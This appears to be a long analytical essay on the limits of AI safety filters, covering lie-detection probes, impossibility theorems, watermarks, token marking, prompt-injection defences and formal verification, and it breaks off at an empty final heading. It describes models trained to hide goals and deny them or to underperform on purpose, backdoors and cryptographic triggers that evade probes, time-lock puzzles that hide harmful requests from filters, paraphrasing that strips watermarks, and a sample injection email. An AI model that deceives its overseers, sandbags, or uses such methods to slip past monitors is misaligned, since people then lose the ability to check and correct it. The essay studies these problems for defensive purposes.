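In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much stronger results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types, in which a reader can usually identify a lie from the conversation itself. For example, the model gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether the answer was accurate. Labels based on the conversation are easy to check and don't depend on which model wrote the text. The best probes read activations from many tokens and several layers of the model, whereas most earlier probes used a single layer.

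Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify. They took two versions of one model, each trained to have a different hidden goal and deny it, and asked both about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. Without the models' reasoning, the two conversations had the same form, so a filter that read only the text could have done no better than chance. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

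If a probe performed this well on the council's 10,000 employees, it would catch nine of the ten spies and wrongly flag about 300 loyal employees. That is far fewer than the polygraph's 1,598, but 97% of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

The probes did less well on some other hidden goals. They were tested on eight specially trained models and had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. The AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.81 on two models that secretly assumed the user was a man or a woman, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

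A probe can also have a high AUROC but low recall, because AUROC reflects every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the researchers fed transcripts of their work to a different model and probed that model's activations. The probe must have picked up signs of falsification in the text, since it had no access to what Gemini believed.

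### Asking questions and reading the reasoning

Developers can try to detect a model's lies by asking it follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and ran a probe on its activations as it answered yes or no. In the other, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and trained a classifier on how strongly the model leaned toward each answer. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's written reasoning and judge whether it had lied.

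Cooney and colleagues compared these methods on models that lied about trivia because a prompt told them to, and on models that had learned to lie in training. For the second group, they looked for evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. One of these models had learned that the user was a woman, and it used the feminine form of the verb when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked whether it knew the user's gender, it reasoned that it did and should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

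The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The figures are medians, except for the judge's score on prompted lies, which is the range for the two models Cooney and colleagues used to build the trained liars.

| Method | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
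| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also tested a model that was made to hide the user's gender by a prompt instead of by training. The first probe was still at chance, so it apparently can't detect this sort of lie at all. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its decline.

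The judge's lead on trained lies is partly due to how the test lies were selected. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the model's reasoning made its belief clear, and the judge reads that reasoning. On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.99 for a model that reasons at length, but 0.53 for Llama, which writes no reasoning before it answers. When a model writes out its reasoning, the judge can look for the model's belief in the text, although written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

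Asking a model directly also works only if the model has accurate information about itself. Llama reported hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have in 31 of 160 questions, while two newer models did so in one and four. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of hidden goals, which used a newer model, the simplest form of questioning did surprisingly well. It compared the model's probability of admitting a lie with its probability of denying one. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their best probes. A developer who can see these probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit of a probe without reading activations.

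Seven of those eight models came from Cooney and colleagues' study, where the earlier probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. Better probes, trained on more varied data, evidently detected a signal that the earlier ones had missed. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also excluded from their test any lie that a judge couldn't recognise from the reasoning.

### What activations can settle

A model's activations give a filter information that the text lacks. The experiment with the two hidden goals shows that this information can reduce errors that are unavoidable from the text alone, so access to activations makes it feasible to detect some lies.

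Researchers still need correct labels to find out which lies those are. In another setting of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it gets a question wrong after a user mentions a harmful purpose but otherwise answers it correctly. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the supposedly correct answers. For the examples labelled as lies, it disagreed with 34% of them. The researchers think that about a third of the underlying questions may have faulty answers. A probe that scored perfectly on such a dataset would have learned some of its labelling mistakes.

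Better answer keys would fix that problem, but some labels are uncertain in principle. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with customers on the free service. When a business customer asked about the hidden goal, the probe detected the model's false denials almost perfectly. When a free customer asked, it flagged only 2% of the denials. Either the probe missed nearly all the lies, or the model in that setting didn't believe it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation.

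The researchers may be right that the model was sincere, but if they explain every miss this way, no result can count against the probe. They did look for other evidence about the model that underperformed at mathematics, for which the probe's AUROC was 0.63. When the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This suggests that the model hadn't previously connected the question with its behaviour, and that the probe had correctly detected little sign of a lie.

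Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector is circular. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher has to show what it really believes, and that is already a form of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only models already caught lying by another method, and these may be easier to catch than the rest. They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal", but think detectors could still be useful as one tool among several. The later results strengthen the case for that use, but they rely on labels from the same methods.

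Even a perfect lie detector would miss a problem that a model sincerely denies. If the mathematics model was sincere when it denied underperforming, the detector would have been right to pass the denial, even though the model was still getting its sums wrong. A developer who cares about the behaviour would learn more from testing the model's mathematics.

The National Research Council advised agencies that use the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they have a better test for people who screen positive, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Developers are in a better position because they can rerun the same model with a prompt that removes the pressure to lie, then compare its answers. But as the Qwen case shows, the new prompt may change the model's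 beliefs as well as its answers.

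## What do the impossibility theorems prove about filters?

An experiment can show that one filter failed, but only a proof can show that every possible filter would. Computer scientists have had relevant proofs since the 1950s. Each proof depends on exact assumptions about what the filter must achieve, what it can read and how much computing power it has, and these often don't match the filters that developers use. The proofs therefore don't necessarily show that filters can't make an AI system safe, although some people interpret them that way.

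### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes. An algorithm decides a property if, for every program, it finishes with a correct yes or no. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone wrote a predictor that was always correct about this. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no perfect predictor exists.

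Now suppose a filter could read any program and tell, without error, whether it would ever delete a user's files. To find out whether some program P stops, we could give the filter a new program with two steps:

1. Run P in isolation, so that nothing P does can affect the user's files.
2. Delete the user's files.

The new program reaches step 2 only if P stops, so we could use the filter's verdict to work out whether P stops. This would work for every P, but we already know that no program can decide this for every P, so the filter can't exist. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour in step 2. Rice considered only the results that programs return, but a program can delete files and never return a result. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for actions.

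Even a short program can cause the difficulty. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or disproved it. A filter that could establish whether this program is safe would settle the conjecture.

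Many properties of a program's text, by contrast, are easy to check. A filter can search for banned phrases in one pass, with one step per character. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a machine's description lists at most 100 states. A filter can even run a program for a thousand steps to check whether it deletes anything in that time.

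This resembles the contrast between card numbers and threats, but "semantic" in Rice's theorem refers to what a program computes, not what a message means to people. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to "I'll be outside your school at three". Amer and colleagues do extend it to messages, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this "is not a theorem about persuasion", and that the word "deception" alone isn't enough to make Rice's theorem apply to lie detectors.

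### Cohen's virus

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) applied this kind of reasoning to computer viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs by inserting a copy of themselves, possibly altered. He imagined a perfect virus detector and a program that runs the detector on its own code. The program does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other files if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

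For every detector, then, there is a program that it misjudges. A second detector might easily catch that program, so the result doesn't mean that some program fools every detector. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. If a virus always begins with the line "1234567", a computer can refuse to run files that begin that way. The attacker can then change the line to "123456", and the defender has to update the detector.

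Since exact detection was impossible, Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses, and watching for events that are rare in normal use. His definition of a virus also covered programs that no one would want to block. For example, a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form that computers can run, counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Antivirus companies have worked with imperfect detection ever since, and Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility result doesn't make the task hopeless.

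### What filters can still do

Rice's theorem rules out a filter that finishes on every program and never makes a mistake. A developer can relax one of these requirements. For example, a cautious filter blocks every program it can't verify as safe, so it lets no harmful program through but also blocks some safe ones.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite text and no algorithm can decide the policy, a filter that passes nothing forbidden must wrongly block infinitely many outputs. These errors can still be rare in practice. A filter that blocked every harmless text longer than the Bible would make infinitely many mistakes, but few users would notice. Amer and colleagues also show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks less than that share of outputs. However, no general method exists for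 building such a filter.

Real models also have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite. In principle, a perfect filter exists as a table with a verdict for each answer. For answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries, so the length limit removes the theoretical obstacle but doesn't give the developer a usable filter.

A limit on running time is more useful. If a program may run for only one minute, a filter can check what it does on a given input by running it for a minute in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always correct can do much better than this on every program. A one-minute check is practical for a single input, but much less so for a program that has to be safe on millions of inputs. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are adversarial, not typical.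 They are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but attackers can write them deliberately.

AI agents are harder to check because they run a program, read the result and then choose the next one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether such an agent will ever run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory, the size of the values it handles and its running time are all limited, an algorithm exists but may take far too long. For example, if the memory holds 100 entries with ten possible values each, a checker that can only observe the agent's choices may have to try about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations before it can be certain.

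The problem is PSPACE-complete even if we can read the agent's code, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all such problems. But this result covers the worst case, and an ordinary agent that books train tickets may be easy to check.

Developers can also accept only programs written to be checked. Some programming languages have no open-ended loops, so every program in them stops. In others, a programmer can attach a proof of safety, and a tool can verify the proof even if it couldn't have found it. Or developers can check a program's actions as it runs instead of checking its code. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on deleting files if it can see and stop every action before it happens, so it doesn't have to predict what the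 program will do. Monitoring actions doesn't help when the harm is in a text that the program delivers, because then the monitor has to evaluate the text.

Some recent claims go further than these results allow. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had extended the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", and some prompt will always get past them. That can't be true without further conditions, since a guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and nothing gets past it. Even if every useful system has such a prompt, an attacker still has to find it, and NIST acknowledges that the proof doesn't show how. NIST recommends constant testing and updates until finding new attacks takes more resources than attackers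 have, which is sensible with or without the theorem.

### Codes that the filter doesn't know

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, were among the first to apply Rice's theorem to language models. They distinguished rules about form, such as a ban on listed slurs, from "semantic censorship", which depends on meaning. They argued that because models can write programs, no filter can reliably enforce rules about what those programs do. They conceded that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have finite inputs, outputs and memory.

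Another argument works for short texts too. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version should also be forbidden for a user who can decode it. For example, moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "allanimalsareequal" into "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", and a reader who knows the rule can recover the original. Suppose that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can reverse. Then any harmless output could be a forbidden text in some code, so a filter that must never pass a forbidden text in any code has to block everything.

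The conclusion follows only because the filter has to allow for every possible code. A filter that worked with probabilities would let a bread recipe through, because nearly everyone who receives one wants to bake bread. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together can often detect that instruction. Most simple codes produce gibberish, which a developer can block without annoying many people.

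Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring. Anthropic's account reviews and trusted-user programmes are examples of such measures.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a coded message can avoid suspicion by reading like an ordinary prompt. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful answers, and any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell those prompts from the innocent ones.

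The proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly lock a message in one, but opening it takes a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the choice of words in an ordinary-looking prompt. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it misses the request, but the model opens the puzzle and obeys.

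Cryptographers believe that time-lock puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. Ball and colleagues use a design from 1996, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Others may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with the newer designs.

The theorem also applies only when the filter does much less computation than the model. In the formal version, the filter's running time must stay below the time needed to open the puzzle raised to some power less than one. If that power were one half, a puzzle that took a million steps to open would be safe only from filters that took well under a thousand. Anthropic's probe-based system adds about 1% to the model's computation, or 10,000 steps on this scale, so a theorem with these numbers wouldn't cover it.

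Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by arguing that an equally powerful filter would make the model unnecessary and would itself have to be aligned. But a company might trust a model to answer "block" or "pass" without trusting it to run a laboratory, and it might be willing to pay for twice the computing. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many actual jailbreaks to the difference in computing power. Google's tests give this some support. Its judge model missed about half as many disguised attacks as a probe that used much less computing power, although the two also differed in how they learned the task.

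The theorem proves that there exists a model with no fast and reliable prompt filter. The model in the proof looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, opens any it finds and follows the instructions inside, which Ball and colleagues call "contrived" behaviour. Nobody has shown that Claude or Gemini behaves this way, so the theorem doesn't show that either lacks such a filter.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have appeared in real systems before. In 2016 an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. The example is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't tell us how often this happens. The theorem would matter most to someone who bought a model from a developer they didn't trust, since that developer could have built in such behaviour on purpose.

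Even for the model in the proof, a second filter that checks outputs might help. The model's answer to the hidden request is almost the same as an ordinary model's answer to the open request, so the filter could catch it if it was recognisably harmful.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For every model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the cryptography.

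This theorem relies on a specially chosen standard of harm as well as a specially chosen model. An output counts as harmful if it contains a puzzle that hides harmful content, and the puzzle can take exponentially longer to open than the output took to write. A human accomplice couldn't open it without a key either. No company's policy defines harm this way. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. Judging whether an answer explains how to purify a restricted chemical is fairly close to that case.

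The theorem is motivated by other outputs, such as a long business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. The harm might become clear only after the company had followed the plan for a year. The theorem proves that some harms are too hard to compute from the text, but it doesn't prove that the harm in a business plan is one of them.

### Does the model need its own judgement?

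The impossibility theorems support the conclusion that nobody can guarantee an outside filter will work for whatever model it guards. Ball and colleagues go further, concluding that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model and that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". But an outside filter can still be very good for a particular model. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts that the model alone would have answered, so the separate filter was better than the model at detecting those attempts.

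The theorems also assume that the filter can't read the model's weights or activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises outside filters for ignoring them and argues for using them. A probe that reads activations might well catch the attack in the main theorem without solving the puzzle itself. Once the model has solved the puzzle, it processes the harmful request much as if the user had typed it openly, and its activations should show this.

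A probe like this would be a separate judge, with its own training and threshold. The proofs therefore show that a judge may need access to the computations of the system it judges, but not that intelligence and judgement must belong to the same system.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that even access to a model's activations isn't enough. The 2026 paper considers a model that misbehaves only on inputs chosen by a cryptographic function with a secret key. Without the key, no fast algorithm can predict which inputs those are. Since the activations are also computed from the input by a fast algorithm, the paper concludes that a probe can't identify those inputs either. But the model has to recognise them to misbehave on them. Its weights must therefore contain the key in some form, and the result of the check should appear somewhere in its activations. Finding that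 result may be hard, but it is a different task from predicting it without the key.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can tamper with a network without any efficient test detecting it, even one with full access to the weights. Their proof covers only networks with a single layer of random weights, which are far simpler than any language model.

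### Three different obstacles

These theorems involve three obstacles, and a developer would respond to each of them differently.

| Obstacle | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Deciding, for every program, whether it ever deletes files | Blocking doubtful programs, limiting running time, or stopping the action itself |
| Too little computing power | A request locked in a time-lock puzzle | A slower and more powerful filter, or a probe that uses the model's own work |
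| Too little information | A question that an engineer and a thief ask in the same words | Account records, or a check on who is asking |

Where the deciding information lies explains the difficulty only in the last row. The Goldbach program's text contains everything that determines whether it is safe, which puts it at the same end of the scale as a card number, yet nobody knows whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle lets the filter read the code and take unlimited time, and so describes the remaining obstacle as "computational, not informational". A filter needs access to the information, a way to work out the answer from it, and enough time to do so.

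Another theorem by Ball and colleagues shows how similar two of these obstacles, missing information and limited computing time, can look. Suppose the attacker and the model share a secret key that the filter doesn't have. If the key is random, as long as the hidden message and used only once, the prompt looks innocent even to a filter with unlimited computing power, because the filter lacks the information to decode it. If they use a short key for many messages, a filter could in principle try every possible key, but this would take too much computing time. In both cases, a developer would see a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt.

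Many of the failures researchers have measured don't fit any row of the table. For example, Google's simple probe missed attacks in very long prompts only because of how it averaged its scores, and a better design fixed that.

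## Can an open-ended category be given a detectable form?

When an item lacks the information a filter needs, somebody may be able to add it. Shops do this when they attach security tags to clothes, so the alarm at the door only has to detect a tag. People have tried the same approach with passwords, test questions, AI-generated videos and texts about dangerous biology. It works best when the item's maker wants the filter to find it.

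### GitHub's access tokens

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, scans code for access tokens that programmers have published by accident. An access token is a long random string that a program uses as a password to someone's GitHub account. Many of the old tokens had 40 characters, all of them digits or letters from a to f, and GitHub says nobody could distinguish them from other encoded data such as hashes. Harmless strings of this kind were constantly present in the scanned data because Git, the software GitHub runs on, labels every saved version of a project with a 40-character hash in the same format.

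GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a new design. A token still has 40 characters, but they now come in three parts:

1. A four-character prefix gives the type of token, such as "ghp_" for a personal access token.
2. Thirty random characters follow, drawn from the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters.
3. The last six characters encode a checksum.

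No Git hash can begin with "ghp_", because Git hashes never contain any of those four characters. GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the scanner's false positive rate to 0.5%, by which it presumably meant the share of flagged strings that aren't tokens. The checksum removes nearly all the rest. There are 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible six-character endings, and only one is right for any given token. By comparison, one random number in ten passes the check on a payment card. Willison (2021) points out that a scanner can verify a token's checksum without consulting GitHub's database.

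The new tokens are no easier to guess than the old ones. The old format's forty characters, with 16 options each, allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, while the new format's thirty characters, with 62 options each, allow about 2¹⁷⁸.

Other companies copied the idea. npm, a registry of JavaScript code, adopted the same kind of prefix and checksum. Vercel, a web hosting company, added prefixes to its keys and now cancels any that GitHub's scanner finds in public code. But nobody assigns prefixes centrally, and Semgrep's *Secrets Story* lists several collisions. Keys from DeepSeek and older keys from OpenAI both begin with "sk-", so a scanner may report a leak to the wrong company. Anyone can also calculate a valid checksum for an invented token.

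GitHub could do this because it makes every GitHub token, and because the owner of a leaked token wants the scanner to find it. But no central office issues threats, and the people who write them have no reason to add a prefix that would help a scanner find them.

### Marks that other people have to respect

Test makers want developers to find test questions in their training data, but they rely on developers to check. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, includes a canary string in its files, which is a sentence asking developers not to train on the material, followed by a long random identifier. Even so, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

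A canary is also useful after training. A model that can complete the identifier must have been trained on text containing it, since the model could not guess it by chance. But that text may have been a forum discussion about canaries rather than the test questions.

Makers of image and video generators attach provenance marks, which record where a file came from. In the most common system, Content Credentials, the generator calculates a hash of the picture, adds a note naming the tool that made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check that neither the picture nor the note has changed. But the record is attached to the file, so a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it.

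In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora, with its credentials intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed where the video came from, in a description that viewers had to open. In the same month the publication Indicator reported an audit in which several large platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. The credentials' format was easy enough to read, but most of the platforms either discarded it or didn't act on it.

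A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version for text. Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the previous token are used to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can count the green tokens.

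Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each token and a text has 200 tokens. Ordinary writing will contain about 100 green tokens, and chance will produce 140 or more only about once in 100 million texts. If the watermarked model writes 70% green tokens, we can therefore be very confident that the text is watermarked. If someone then paraphrases the text, the share might fall to 60%. Chance alone produces 120 or more green tokens about once in 350 texts, so checking a million honest essays at that threshold would falsely accuse nearly 3,000 students. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but removes half of the excess green tokens, because the mark was in the choice of words.

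Image watermarks have a similar weakness. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner altered watermarked images without access to the detectors. The most robust of the seven schemes they tested then detected its watermark in only 43% of the altered images. Someone who wants to deceive people can also use an open-weight generator that adds no watermark.

Even a perfect mark would show only that a certain tool made a video, but most people care more about whether the video is deceptive. A marked video may be a harmless birthday greeting, and a genuine recording of a riot can deceive people if its caption gives the wrong date.

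### Marking dangerous text instead of deleting it

A developer has full control over its own training data, so nobody can strip the marks there. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, use this to keep a model from giving out dangerous biology without making it ignorant of biology. They call the method Token Inoculation:

1. A program scores each sentence in a collection of biology papers for hazard and inserts a special marker before every sentence above a threshold.
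2. The model trains on the marked text. It never learns to produce the marker, only what tends to follow it.
3. In fine-tuning, the model sees hazardous questions in two forms. When the marker comes before the answer, the answer is the correct one. Without the marker, the answer is a refusal.
4. In use, the company leaves the marker out, so the model refuses.

The largest of the models tested most closely, with 14 billion parameters, originally answered 79.2% of hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly. After Token Inoculation, it answered 17.9% correctly, while its score on harmless biology, virology and general subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the hazardous score to 1.9% but also lowered the harmless score to 47.9%.

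Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more selectively when it has learned the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied how many of the marked answers in fine-tuning were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). Maini and colleagues' results on refusals were consistent with this.

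A user can't unlock the answers by typing the marker into a question; doing so slightly increased refusals. When the company's software puts the marker at the start of the answer, the hazardous score returns to 80.4%. The company could therefore serve approved biologists and the public with the same model. Someone who downloaded the weights could also insert the marker, but Lee and colleagues exclude that case.

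The marker is easy to detect, but a program still had to decide where to put it. Lee and colleagues collected sentences containing laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", and others containing clinical terms such as "patient" and "symptom". A sentence's hazard score measures how much closer its wording is to the laboratory group than to the clinical group. The program marked 40.5% of sentences at the chosen threshold. These included the textbook immunology fact that natural killer cells and T cells control cells infected with the Epstein-Barr virus. Marking fewer sentences left the model answering more of the hazardous questions, while marking far more lowered its score on ordinary virology.

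Users' questions don't come with markers either, so the model has to recognise hazardous ones from their meaning. When Lee and colleagues asked for written answers instead of multiple choice, the model refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. Ordinary refusal training had produced a worse rate on the virology questions, 48.2%, but 30.1% is still high enough to frustrate virology students.

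### Agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent that answers someone's email has to read messages from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in such a message, or on a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. A developer can train a filter to spot these instructions, and sometimes this works extremely well. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 54.53% of the time against an undefended agent and never when GPT-4.1 screened the incoming text.

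Real attackers can be subtler. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that looks like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring. It asks for an employee's name and address and mentions that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time. According to OpenAI, filters on incoming text usually don't catch attacks this well developed, because recognising them is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". Whether the email is an attack depends on whether the compliance system exists and who runs it, and a filter can't determine either from the email.

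OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who often hears false stories and whose software caps the refunds she can give. An attack needs a way in, such as an email, and a way to do damage, such as sending data to a stranger. OpenAI's Safe Url system monitors the second, so it doesn't have to determine whether anybody lied. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for permission.

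*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which applies such limits throughout an agent's work. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting."

1. A language model that sees only this request writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
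2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and fills in the name and the address.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before every action, the software checks these records against fixed policies.

An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. The attacker can still replace Bob's address, but the policy allows the document to go only to people who have permission to read it, so the software blocks the email.

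*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built at Microsoft. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. It blocks consequential actions once untrusted data has entered the planning model's context, so it keeps such data out where it can. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but attacks got through when the same design ran without them.

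Both approaches can stop an agent from doing its job. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when not under attack. *SPA* (2026) reports its own flow-control figures, and *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that flags injected instructions.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Limits where data may go | 84% | 77% |
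| Flow control in *SPA* | Limits where data may go | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| PIGuard | Looks for malicious text | 89.5% | 54.4% |

The agents used different models, so the rows don't show which defence is best. In *SPA*, flow control lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 0.4% to zero, and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The agent already wrote its plan before reading untrusted data, which had apparently prevented most attacks.

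Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user tells an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the agent has to take instructions from the list. When colleagues can add to that list, a fixed policy must either trust their entries or block them, and somebody has to judge which requests are reasonable. Limits on data flow also don't prevent harm within the permitted flow. For example, a malicious email could make the agent send a false summary to the right manager. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) accordingly treats decisions about tools and memory as able to contain or amplify an agent's weaknesses.

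### Proving an exact property

If a property has an exact definition, a developer can sometimes prove that a program has it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 widely used open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record any crash. Each test was meant to end in a normal exit, without a crash or memory error, and Claude proved that it always would. A small, trusted proof checker verified each step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found and patched bugs,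 hundreds of them according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works on every program. Claude needed to succeed only on particular programs, and Anthropic published the specifications of some targets it couldn't prove.

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points to the libraries, on a simplified model of one kind of processor running Linux. A library that calculated the wrong answer without crashing would still satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, where software breaks a rule that its developers never wrote down. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails.

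Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, show how a correct proof can establish something useless. Researchers took a program that translates mathematics into formal language and gave it a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The program declared *x* to be a whole number of zero or more. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements were accepted by the proof software, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the originals.

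People still have to check the specification, although this may be far less work than checking everything. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code of the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can therefore concentrate on those 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the text. The reviewer still has to judge whether they match what "secure" ought to mean, which the proof checker can't determine.

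### Rules and standards

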